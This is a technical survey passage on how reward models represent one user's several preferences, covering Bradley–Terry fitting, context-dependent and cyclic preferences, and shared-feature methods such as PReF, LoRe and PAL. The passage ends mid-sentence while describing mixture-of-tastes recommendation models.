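# Modelling One User's Several Preferences in Learned Reward Models

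## What it means for one user to have several preferences

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that estimates how much a person would like the response. A language model can write millions of answers, more than people can read, so developers collect a limited set of human judgements, train the reward model on them and use it to score the rest. They can use the scores to pick the best of several answers or to guide the training of the language model itself, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

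Most of those judgements are comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response the user chose. Much of the evidence on how real users differ comes from two public datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, for which 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. Researchers turn those ratings into comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries and released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators from the same countries.

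A comparison can reveal a user's preference only if the two responses differ in a way that matters to the user, but language models tend to give similar answers. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. They raised the share to 60% by asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", and they used this technique to build Community Alignment. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to keep length from swaying the ratings, so a user with strong feelings about long answers had little chance to show them.

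### From choices to scores

To get from choices to scores, most reward models use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the user chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training starts from recorded choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. The penalty for one comparison is 0.11 if the model gave the chosen response a 90% chance, and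 2.30 if it gave that response only 10%.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the result, so scores for different prompts need not share a scale.

The probability can be read in two ways. It usually stands for the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, argue that it should instead express how likely a single decision maker thinks they are to prefer A. The same figure of 70% might mean that seven people in ten always choose A, or that one person chooses A seven times in ten.

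A developer who pools everybody's comparisons and fits one reward function cannot tell those two situations apart. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, give the simplest case: one user prefers a formal response to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and the model gives both responses about equal scores, which suits neither user. If 70% of users prefer the formal response, the model scores it ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the casual one and is wrong about every user in the remaining 30%. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that the Bradley–Terry model allows for random noise in people's choices but not for hidden differences between people.

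Personalised reward models deal with this by giving each user a separate set of scores. Most still assume each user has one taste, so the same averaging can happen within one person's data.

### Five kinds of disagreement within one person

A user may care about several things at once and trade them off at a constant rate. For example, someone choosing recipes may like few ingredients and a short cooking time, and always accept two more ingredients to save ten minutes, whether the recipe is for soup or cake. One score fully describes these preferences. It is the sum w₁ × (fewness of ingredients) + w₂ × (speed), where the user weights w₁ and w₂ are constant.

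People seem to carry some weights from one conversation to the next. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight in participants' ratings than any other feature. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, as we would expect if their taste were stable. Requests in the same conversation, which participants wrote after their ratings, had no detectable link to the weight they gave length. Participants also differed in what they requested, with 24% asking at least once for something longer or more detailed and 7% for something shorter.

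Other preferences switch with the context, meaning the prompt and the situation in which the user chooses. Kula (2018), in *Mixture-of-tastes Models for Representing Users with Diverse Interests*, a paper on systems that recommend films and products, describes a viewer who watches short television programmes during the week and long films at the weekend. Kula adds that some apparent switching comes from two people sharing an account. The situation can also override a taste that has not changed. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, imagine a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. The right answer is the hand-poured coffee if the user's wristband has enough credit, or coffee from the self-service urn if the credit covers only that.

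Current language models often apply a stored preference where it doesn't belong when they write their own answers. Lu and colleagues gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a stored preference and two situations, only one of which called for using it. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs, and answered both appropriately in only 3.6% to 18.3%. In the coffee case, Claude Opus 5 told the user with too little credit to skip the urn and visit a different shop later. The test covered models that write answers using a note about the user, so it does not measure reward models directly, but a fixed weight in a reward model produces the same mistake of applying one preference everywhere. There are also hints in PRISM that general and situational preferences differ. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities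 that participants called important in a survey and the reasons they gave for their choices in conversation, though the task's design may partly explain this.

Preferences can also conflict within the same response. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together and wants a two-line answer that covers every serious risk. Each added warning makes the answer more complete but longer. If the user traded brevity for warnings at a constant rate, a weighted sum would again be enough. But the rate probably varies. The user prefers a shorter answer until it leaves out a vital warning, and then no amount of brevity makes up for the omission.

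*Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports what happens when a system acts on only one of two conflicting preferences. The experiment compared answers with and without a stored cue that the user prefers short ones. With the cue, the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it kept fell from 88% to 70%. That share fell by seven percentage points for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash. All three models cut optional material more than critical material, but a user who once asked for short answers would hardly have meant to give up the critical items that were lost.

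A user's preferences can also change over time. A person learning to program wants every line explained, and a year later wants only the code. The old and new comparisons contradict each other, as the weekday and weekend choices do, but they call for different treatment. A system has good reason to discount the beginner's choices, because that preference may never return, while the weekday preference returns every Monday. PersonaMem, a benchmark for assistants with memory, uses user profiles that evolve in this way.

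The last kind is noise. A person choosing between two nearly identical drafts of an email picks one on a whim and might pick the other tomorrow. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons between answers to their own questions after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rose to 74% where they had first called one response much better, and fell to 59% where they had called it slightly better.

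If each choice is an independent draw in which the user picks the favoured response with probability p, two draws agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. Under these assumptions, no reward model could predict more than about 80% of these people's single choices. With only 75 comparisons, sampling error alone would allow a true rate of agreement anywhere from roughly 57% to 79%.

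The Bradley–Terry probability was designed for only one kind of inconsistency, which is noise. A model with too little structure wrongly fits the other kinds as noise too.

### The coding-and-history user

A hypothetical user always prefers short answers to coding questions and long answers to history questions. Two thirds of this user's comparisons are about coding. In every pair, one response is exactly one unit (say, 100 words) shorter than the other. A reward model that describes the user with a single brevity weight w scores the shorter response w points higher on every prompt and predicts that the user will choose it with probability σ(w).

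Fitting w means maximising the average log-probability of the choices,

(2/3) ln σ(w) + (1/3) ln σ(−w).

The maximum lies where σ(w) = 2/3, which gives w = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Since w is positive, the fitted model always gives the shorter response a higher reward. It predicts the user's preference correctly on every coding question and incorrectly on every history question, and its accuracy is 67%.

Adding more comparisons in the same proportion would not change the weight. If coding makes up a share p of the data, the weight settles at ln(p/(1 − p)). With 90% coding, the weight is 2.20 and the model is 90% accurate, but it gets every history question wrong. Kula describes the same effect in recommendation, where a dominant taste can overpower more niche ones. With an even split, the weight is zero, so the user seems indifferent to length even though length decided every choice.

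A weight of 0.69 also fits a different user, one who mildly prefers brevity and picks the shorter answer two times in three on every topic. Accuracy is 67% for both users, even though the coding-and-history user's choices are perfectly predictable from the prompt and the mild user's are hard to predict. Lee and colleagues make a related complaint about methods that store one point per user. These methods imply the same certainty about a user who sticks to one style as about a user who moves between several.

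The problem comes from the fixed weighting, which applies one number per user to the same measure of brevity on every prompt, and not from the Bradley–Terry model. The Bradley–Terry formula never compares a coding answer with a history answer, so the score can be +3 × brevity when the prompt is about coding and −3 × brevity when it is about history. This is still a single, ordinary reward function. It gives each of this user's choices a probability of 95%, and its accuracy is 100%.

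The same applies to most of the other kinds. A score can represent the learner who outgrew explanations if the context includes the date. It can represent the reader with the two medicines if it drops steeply when a serious warning is missing. In each case the system needs access to the relevant fact. It can tell from a prompt whether a question is about coding, but the prompt may not include the day of the week or the credit on a wristband.

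Separate weights for coding and history require more data, because there are two numbers to estimate and only a third of the comparisons bear on the history weight. If nearly everybody likes short code and long history answers, a reward model that depends on the prompt can learn the pattern from the whole population, without any data from this user. Personal data become necessary when a user's preferences change between contexts differently from other people's, and the system must then select the right preference for each context.

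### What no single score can represent

If a user prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A for the same prompt, a score would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Making the score depend on the prompt doesn't help, because all three choices share one prompt. Any ranking of the three responses gets at most two of the three choices right. If the user makes the three choices equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, and the user again appears indifferent.

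Even a careful user can produce such cycles. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that choices can become systematically intransitive, or cyclic, when the objects have several aspects and different aspects determine the choice in different comparisons. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) gives the example of an annotator who prefers sentence A to B and B to C because of their grammar, but C to A because C is more fluent.

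A user can apply the same rule every time and still have cyclic preferences. Suppose three travel plans rank A, B, C on price, B, C, A on speed and C, A, B on comfort, and the user compares two plans at a time, choosing the one that wins on at least two criteria. A beats B on price and comfort, B beats C on price and speed, and C beats A on speed and comfort. This is the paradox of majority voting, with criteria in place of voters. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, build a statistical model that decides each comparison by a vote among several scores, and they show that three dimensions are enough to represent cycles of any length and strength. Pooling the votes of three people who each have a consistent ranking can also produce a cycle, so a cycle in pooled data is not evidence that any one person has cyclic tastes.

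General preference models drop the assumption of a single score. In the version of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, each response receives a list of numbers. With two numbers per response, A = (a₁, a₂) and B = (b₁, b₂), the model computes

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

and takes σ(s) as the probability that the user chooses A. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of s, as it should. If the pairs of numbers are points on a circle of radius one, s is the sine of the angle from A round to B, and A wins whenever B lies less than half a turn ahead. Place A, B and C a third of a turn apart. Each then beats the next with s = 0.87, or a probability of about 70%, and the cycle closes. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case: set the second number to the same constant c for every response, and s becomes c × (a₁ − b₁), an ordinary difference between scores.

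To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of artificial cycles over qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in all four, while a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted between 50% and 63%. No score can predict more than 67% of the comparisons in complete three-way cycles, so the Bradley–Terry result reflects a limit of the representation that longer training would not have removed. The experiment shows what the two kinds of model can express, but not how often real users have cyclic preferences, because the researchers put the cycles there. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models without built-in cycles, their model led the Bradley–Terry model by 7.4 points when both used a language model with two billion parameters, but by only 1.3 points when both used one with eight billion.

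A model that can represent cycles may be unable to represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. On the circle, no fourth response can beat A, B and C all at once, because all three would have to lie within the half-turn ahead of it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that longer lists of numbers help only up to a point, since for any fixed length, some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Yet users surely do find some answers better than everything else on offer. The paper's solution is to add an ordinary difference between scores for overall quality to a cyclic term for the rest.

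Allowing intransitive preferences also makes a model harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no parametric model capable of expressing them can have a concave log-likelihood, which would guarantee that a hill-climbing algorithm does not get stuck at a merely local peak. Losing this guarantee matters for a small model that fits a few weights to fixed features, but it matters less when the whole reward model is a neural network, which already lacks the guarantee.

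Formenti and colleagues add an argument about accuracy. They consider K responses to one prompt, with n judgements on each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and assume that an ordinary score really does govern the choices: the probability of choosing response i over response j is ½ + rᵢ − rⱼ. An estimator that assumes no structure has to learn each pair separately, from the n judgements on that pair. An estimator that assumes a score can draw on all K − 1 pairs in which a response takes part. With confidence 1 − δ, the worst error on any pair is then at most

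√( ln(K(K − 1)/δ) / 2n ) for the pair-by-pair estimator, and

√( 2(K − 1) ln(2K/δ) / nK² ) for the score-based one.

The first bound is larger by a factor of order √K. With ten responses, 100 judgements per pair and 95% confidence, the two bounds are about 0.19 and 0.10.

This is a toy case, and it favours the score in two ways. The true preferences contain no cycle, so the score's restrictive assumption introduces no error; if they did, the score-based estimate would stay wrong however many judgements were collected. The pair-by-pair estimator is also cruder than the models people build, which give each response its own list of numbers and so share information between pairs. The formulas give only upper bounds on the errors, not their actual size. It still seems right that a model that rules out fewer patterns needs more data to narrow the rest down to one.

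Data on any single user are scarce. Finding a cycle requires the same person's choices on all three pairs among the same three responses, preferably more than once, because someone who tosses a coin for each choice produces a cycle one time in four. PRISM has about five conversations per person. Its ratings also cannot contain a cycle among the answers to one prompt, because participants placed those answers on a single sliding scale, which always puts them in order.

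## Representing a user by one set of weights over shared reward features

The commonest design for a personalised reward model gives all users the same list of scoring functions and lets each user weight them differently. These scoring functions are the reward features, φ₁ to φ_K. Each takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number. User u's preference profile is a list of K user weights, λ_u, and the user's reward is the weighted sum

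r_u(x, y) = λ_u · φ(x, y) = λ_u1 φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_uK φ_K(x, y).

Suppose a user has weights (1.2, −0.8) over two features, and so likes whatever the first feature measures and dislikes whatever the second measures. Response A has features (1.0, 0.2), so it scores 1.2 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.04. Response B has features (0.5, 1.0), so it scores 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1.0 = −0.2. The gap is 1.24, so under the Bradley–Terry model the user chooses A with probability σ(1.24) ≈ 0.78. For a user with weights (0.4, 0.9), the same responses score 0.58 and 1.10, so that user chooses B with probability σ(0.52) ≈ 0.63.

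The ratio of the weights gives the rate at which a user trades one feature for the other. The first user will accept up to 1.5 more units of the disliked feature for one more unit of the liked one. The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently the user chooses. Halving both weights to (0.6, −0.4) keeps A preferred to B but lowers the probability of choosing A to 0.65.

### Learning the features and weights together

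The idea comes from recommendation systems. The scores users would give films can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are unknown because each user compares only a few films. Collaborative ranking fills them in by assuming that K numbers per user and K numbers per film are enough to produce the whole table.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models. Each column now stands for a prompt-response pair. There are far too many possible texts to store K numbers for each, so a function computes the K numbers from the text instead.

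Training fits this function and the weights of all the training users at the same time. When user u chooses y⁺ over y⁻, the penalty is

−ln σ( λ_u · [φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)] ),

and the training algorithm adjusts both λ_u and φ to reduce the total. Two users with opposite tastes can therefore help to build the same feature. If one always picks the longer answer and the other always picks the shorter, their choices cancel out in a population-only model. Here, both sets of choices are evidence that length matters, and the two users end up with weights of opposite sign.

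For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the K weights. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that this is ordinary logistic regression, so the fitting algorithm cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best one. Fitting only the weights also takes much less data than training a separate reward model for the user. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a model trained on one person's choices alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as their shared-feature model needed to match it.

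Learning the features as well is harder, because the penalty depends on the product of the features and the weights, and both are unknown. If the features are poorly estimated, the weights that fit them best are misleading, and training with those weights then changes the features in the wrong direction. Training can settle on a bad solution, and which solution it reaches depends on the starting point.

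### PReF: free weights and a matrix-factorisation start

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF. Its weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones. A language model with half a billion parameters reads the prompt and the response and outputs K numbers, which are the features.

To find a good starting point, PReF arranges the training choices in a table with one row per user and one column per pair of responses. A cell contains 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if the user chose the second. Singular value decomposition finds the K numbers per user and K numbers per pair whose products best approximate this table. The user numbers become the initial weights, and PReF trains the language model to reproduce the pair numbers from the text of each pair. It then refines features and weights together using the Bradley–Terry penalty, with a further penalty on the squared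 size of the weights to keep them from growing without limit. In tests over ten training runs, dropping either the starting point or the size penalty made the results vary more between runs.

The table is useful only if several users judge the same pairs, since a column with one entry cannot show how users differ. Few public datasets have this overlap. PRISM has almost none, because its participants rated answers in their own conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore relied mostly on simulated users.

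They built their main dataset, Attributes, from seven qualities that each have two directions:

| Quality | Some users prefer | Others prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | short answers | long answers |
| Formality | casual wording | formal wording |
| Humour | a serious tone | jokes |
| Engagement | answers that don't try to engage them | answers that draw them in |
| Politeness | rudeness | good manners |
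| Enthusiasm | restraint | visible excitement |
| Confidence | expressions of doubt | a sure tone |

Each simulated user has two traits from different qualities, such as concise and humorous. There are 21 ways to pick two qualities and four ways to pick their directions, which makes 84 users. GPT-4o made each user's choices after being told that it preferred responses with those two traits. Every user judged the same 100 pairs of responses, with each pair shown in both orders to offset any bias towards the response shown first.

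After 5, 10 and 20 choices from a new user, PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85% on this dataset. The variational method of Poddar and colleagues, which uses a neural network to turn a user's choices into a profile, scored 78%, 80% and 80%. PAL, the prototype method described below, scored 56%, 59% and 61%. The paper's text describes these percentages as AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate the two possible choices, but its table calls them win rates against unpersonalised responses. On either measure, PReF was no better than the variational method after five choices but scored higher after 10 and 20.

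Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on PRISM, but replaced the participants' real choices with simulated ones. GPT-4o read each participant's survey answers and predicted which response that participant would prefer, and 50 simulated participants judged each pair. With fewer than ten choices from a new user, PReF's AUC was 10% to 15% higher than that of a population-only model. Responses selected with PReF beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Personalising with the instructions that participants had written for their ideal assistant won 61.9% of the time. A language model also judged these comparisons, so the figures measure how well PReF recovers GPT-4o's predictions of each participant's preferences, which may be simpler and more consistent than the participant's real preferences.

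One experiment used 28 human volunteers. Each made 15 choices, from which PReF estimated their weights on the features it had learned from the simulated Attributes users. Each volunteer then compared 15 personalised answers with GPT-4o's ordinary answers. Overall, they preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some volunteers preferred it almost every time, and others were close to indifferent.

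This result suggests that features learned from simulated users carry over to real ones, but it is weak evidence that individual weights caused the wins. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in technical fields at Harvard and MIT, and may well have shared tastes. The experiment did not include answers chosen to suit the group's average taste, so we can't tell how many of the same comparisons those answers would also have won.

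### LoRe: weights that sum to one

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, requires each user's weights to be zero or positive and add up to 1, so the user's reward is a weighted average of the features.

LoRe's features are also simpler. An existing reward model, which LoRe leaves unchanged, converts the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the text. Each feature is a weighted sum of those numbers. With ten features and 1,000 training users, LoRe learns 40,960 numbers for the features and 10,000 for the users, and each new user adds ten. The variational method has about 2.4 million parameters in the same set-up. Bose and colleagues try between 2 and 50 features and choose the number that gives the best predictions on a validation set.

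LoRe's training objective averages the penalty over each user's comparisons, then adds up these averages. A user with 200 comparisons therefore has no more influence on the features than one with five. This keeps users with little data from being outweighed, but it also gives a lot of influence to a few possibly noisy choices. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues had fewer than four comparisons per training user on average.

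Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that a data-formatting error inflated the accuracies Bose and colleagues published for LoRe, so those accuracies are not a sound guide to how well the design works. In one test, Bose and colleagues also simulated users by giving each one non-negative weights, adding up to 1, over ten existing reward models. These users have exactly the form that LoRe assumes, so even a perfect result would be little evidence of how well it works for people whose preferences have another form.

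### PAL: users as mixtures of prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Every response is a point in a space, every user has an ideal point, and the user prefers whichever response is closer to it. PAL learns K prototype points and places each user at a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so the user's profile is again K numbers.

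An ideal point can describe a user who wants a moderate amount of something. Suppose a user's ideal answer is 150 words long. If L is the answer's length in hundreds of words, the reward is −(L − 1.5)², so an answer of 150 words gets 0, one of 50 words gets −1 and one of 300 words gets −2.25. A single weight on length can't represent this preference, because it makes longer answers always better or always worse.

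Yet the ideal point is a weighted sum in disguise. Expanding the square gives

−(L − 1.5)² = −L² + 3L − 2.25.

The constant is the same for every response, so it cancels out of every comparison. This leaves a weight of −1 on the feature L² and 3 on the feature L. A user with an ideal length of 400 words has weights of −1 and 8. Chen and colleagues show that the same holds in any number of dimensions if the map that places texts in the space is linear. In practice they use a neural network as the map, and the reward is then no longer linear in the user's weights.

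Their second version, PAL-B, replaces the prototype points with prototype mappings g₁ to g_K, which depend on the prompt. The user's reward is

r_u(x, y) = Σₖ w_uk ⟨f(y), gₖ(x)⟩,

where f(y) represents the response as a list of numbers and the angle brackets multiply two such lists entry by entry and add up the results. As Bose and colleagues point out, this is a weighted sum whose features are ⟨f(y), gₖ(x)⟩. Chen and colleagues recommend this version as the default, because the version with fixed points took more engineering effort to train well.

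One test of PAL used summaries of Reddit posts, with labels from an earlier study that had replaced the annotators' real choices. In these labels, a majority of users always preferred the longer summary and a minority always preferred the shorter, so users differed only in which length they preferred. With two prototypes, PAL-B predicted 92.8% of held-out choices by users in the training data. For new users it reached 91.6% after ten comparisons each, and increasing that to 100 added less than half a percentage point. With one prototype, which amounts to a population-only model, its accuracy was 60%. The experiment shows that PAL can discover two opposed groups without being told that they exist, and can quickly assign a new person to one of them.

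A similar experiment with images gave one group of users a preference for reddish pictures and another a preference for bluish ones. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, against 75.4% for a population-only model. The original data, a collection of choices between generated images called Pick-a-Pic, contained little disagreement for a personalised model to learn. More than one user had judged 12,487 of the training pairs, and they agreed on 94% of them. Chen and colleagues fitted the original data with a single prototype, so PAL's 2.5-point improvement over an earlier reward model on that data did not come from modelling individual preferences.

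With too few prototypes, a model again averages across different users, which personalisation is meant to avoid. In a simulation with three groups of users, PAL with one prototype placed it near the middle of the three true ones and was 72% accurate. With two, it matched one prototype to a real group and placed the other between the remaining two groups, and accuracy rose to 84%. With three, it matched all the groups and was 91% accurate.

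Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how much data the linear version needs. For a new user who supplies m comparisons, after training on N users with embeddings of D numbers, the excess error is at most of order

√( (D² + DK²) / N ) + √( K / m ),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The second term covers the new user's own weights. It depends on the number of prototypes and not on the size of the embedding, which is the main attraction of sharing features. The first term covers errors in the shared part of the model, and only more training users can reduce it. It becomes small only when N is well above D². For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, D² is about 17 million, whereas PRISM has 1,500 participants. The bound explains why the design could work with few comparisons per user, but it doesn't guarantee that it will on datasets of the present size.

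### Opposite tastes and the sign of a weight

Whether weights can be negative matters most when there are few features. Suppose brevity is the only feature, so each user's reward is w × brevity. If w can't be negative, no user can rank a long answer above a short one, so the model can't represent someone who prefers long answers. If each user's weights must also add up to 1, every w equals 1 and all users have the same reward. With signed weights, a user who prefers short answers can have a weight of +1 and a user who prefers long ones can have a weight of −1.

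Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this on simulated users with conflicting tastes. With one feature, LoRe's held-out accuracy was 50.9%, about the same as guessing, while a model with signed weights reached 89.0%. With two features, LoRe reached 88.8%. It can represent opposite tastes by learning brevity and its opposite as separate features. Weights of w and 1 − w then give a total of (2w − 1) × brevity, which runs from full dislike to full liking as w goes from 0 to 1.

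One extra feature is enough in general, however many qualities are involved. Take two qualities, brevity b and formality f, and four users who like or dislike each of them with strength 1. Plotted by their signed weights, the users are the corners of a square, and a triangle can enclose any square. One such triangle corresponds to the features

3b − f, −3b − f, and 2f.

The user who likes both qualities has weights ⅓, 0 and ⅔, since ⅓(3b − f) + ⅔(2f) = b + f. The user who likes brevity and dislikes formality has weights ⅔, ⅓ and 0. For J qualities, a shape with J + 1 corners can enclose any finite group of users, so J + 1 features with LoRe's restriction can represent any finite group of users that J features with signed weights can.

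By this count, eight features are enough for the seven two-way qualities in the Attributes dataset, and Shenfeld and colleagues gave PAL eight prototypes. PAL scored far lower there than on the Reddit summaries, probably more because it was difficult to fit to 84 kinds of user than because it could not represent them. Each team also had more reason to get its own method working than a rival's.

The restriction leaves out new users who are more extreme than the training users. Someone who likes brevity and formality twice as strongly, with a reward of 2b + 2f, falls outside the triangle above, so no permitted weights produce that reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for PAL. But the restriction also keeps the estimated weights from growing without limit. If a new user picks the shorter answer in all of their first three comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as the brevity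 weight grows, and unrestricted logistic regression would push the weight towards infinity. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 prevents this, as does PReF's penalty on large weights. PAL and PReF both still store a single best estimate of the weights, so Lee and colleagues replace it with a probability distribution over weights.

### Why a feature is not a named taste

If the weights are unconstrained, the data cannot support interpreting the features as human tastes and the weights as a description of the person. Lee and colleagues interpret features in this way, describing each as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality, and Barreto and colleagues interpret each as a criterion that people use.

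Return to the user with weights (1.2, −0.8), and suppose that the two features really are brevity b and formality f. Now replace them with their sum, b + f, and their difference, b − f. The same user's reward is

1.2b − 0.8f = 0.2(b + f) + 1.0(b − f).

Response A, with b = 1.0 and f = 0.2, has a sum of 1.2 and a difference of 0.8, so it still scores 0.24 + 0.80 = 1.04. Response B still scores −0.2. Every prediction for every user stays the same, but the weights are now (0.2, 1.0), so the first feature, which used to have the larger weight, now has little weight.

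The general argument takes one line. For any invertible K × K matrix R,

λ_u · φ = (R⁻ᵀ λ_u) · (Rφ),

so the features Rφ with weights R⁻ᵀλ_u fit any set of comparisons exactly as well as the original features and weights. More data cannot settle which version is right, because the versions never disagree about a choice. What sufficiently rich data can determine is each user's reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and the full set of rewards that can be built from the features.

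Comparisons between users' profiles also depend on the arbitrary scale of each feature. Take one user with weights (1.2, −0.8) and another with (1.2, 0.8), who disagree completely about the second feature. If that feature's scale grows by a factor of ten, its weights become −0.08 and 0.08 to keep the rewards the same. The two profiles now look almost identical, although the users disagree as much as before. A developer who groups users by the distance between their weights could put these two in the same group. It would be safer to compare the rewards that each profile gives to the same set of responses.

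PReF's penalty on large weights removes only part of the ambiguity. It discourages some changes of scale, but rotating the features rotates the weights without changing their length, so the penalty is the same for every rotation. LoRe's restriction doesn't determine the features uniquely either, since many different triangles enclose the same four users. A good set of features may also have no natural names, as features like 3b − f in the example above show.

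Shenfeld and colleagues labelled the principal components of PReF's learned features, which are the directions along which the responses vary most, rather than the features themselves. They showed GPT-4 the responses at both ends of each component. The resulting labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", close to some of the qualities they had used to create the data. This improves on naming the raw features because rotating the features doesn't change their principal components, although stretching one feature still can. The procedure was also easier to check here than it would be with real users, whose true tastes nobody knows in advance.

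### Which kinds of user the weighted sum can represent

A weighted sum suits people whose preferences apply everywhere and trade off at a constant rate, such as the recipe user of the previous section and PReF's simulated users. A simulated user's preferences for concise and humorous answers conflict when the choice is between a long funny answer and a short dry one, but their relative weights are enough to predict the choice. No user in the Attributes dataset wants concise answers to some prompts and verbose answers to others, so PReF's results there are evidence only about additive preferences.

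Each feature can be any function that a neural network can represent. For the reader with the two medicines, one feature could measure brevity and another could penalise a missing warning, and the reward would still be a weighted sum of the two.

The same approach works for the coding-and-history user if the features depend on the prompt. Let φ₁ equal brevity when the prompt is about coding and zero otherwise, and let φ₂ equal brevity when the prompt is about history and zero otherwise. Weights of (3, −3) then produce the prompt-dependent score described in the previous section. One fixed set of weights can therefore represent a taste that changes with context, because the features account for the context.

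Whether training produces such features depends on the users in the training data. Each person's liking for brevity can be described by two numbers, one for coding and one for history. If the training users are all either (3, 3) or (−3, −3), a single feature for overall brevity explains all their choices, and separating the topics would not improve the fit. A later user who likes brevity in coding but dislikes it in history is (3, −3), which is not a multiple of (3, 3), so the best available weight is the compromise of 0.69 from the previous section. If enough training users have preferences that vary by topic, a second feature reduces the training penalty and the model can learn it.

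PAL-B has some of this flexibility, because each prototype mapping can favour short answers to coding prompts and long answers to history prompts. But a user's mixture of prototypes is the same for every prompt, so a user whose preferences match one prototype on coding and another on history needs a further prototype that combines the two.

Features also depend on the information in the embedding. Length decided every label in the Reddit experiment, but the fixed-point version of PAL with two prototypes scored only 52.9% using frozen embeddings from one small language model and 73.0% using frozen embeddings from another. When Chen and colleagues trained the first language model along with the rest of PAL, accuracy rose to 90.0%. LoRe's features are linear functions of a frozen embedding, so they can distinguish a short coding answer from a short history answer only if the embedding represents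 that difference in a form a weighted sum can pick out.

Even when the features can be learned, the model must estimate more weights for each new user. Seven qualities that can each count differently in five kinds of context require up to 35 weights instead of seven. By the √(K/m) term in Chen and colleagues' bound, a user would need to supply five times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of features on the simulated PRISM data, with 40 comparisons per user, and found little improvement beyond six. With 35 weights, 40 comparisons would provide barely more than one per weight.

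## Representing a user by several tastes that apply in different contexts

One fixed set of user weights can follow a user from coding to history only if the shared reward features already separate the two topics. Another design stores several tastes for the same user and adds a selector, a function that takes the context and returns how much each taste should count. With M tastes, the user's reward is

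r_u(x, y) = π₁(x) r_u1(x, y) + … + π_M(x) r_uM(x, y),

where r_um is the score under taste m. The selector's outputs, π₁ to π_M, are zero or positive and add up to 1.

### Mixtures of tastes in recommendation

Recommendation systems used this design before reward models did. An ordinary system describes each user with a single vector, or list of numbers. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) shows the weakness of this approach with a user who watches videos about cars and cooking. A method that averages the two interests places the user in an empty region between them. The user's next video was about cars, and the method's closest match to it had a cosine similarity of only 0.199, where 1 means the same direction. Most users seem to have several interests. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) sorts electronics products into 64 clusters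 and reports that most users had interacted with products in at least three, and that recommendations became less accurate as that number rose.

In the mixture-of-tastes model, Kula gives user i a table U_i of m taste vectors and a table A_i of m relevance vectors, one for each taste. The score for an item with vector e_j is

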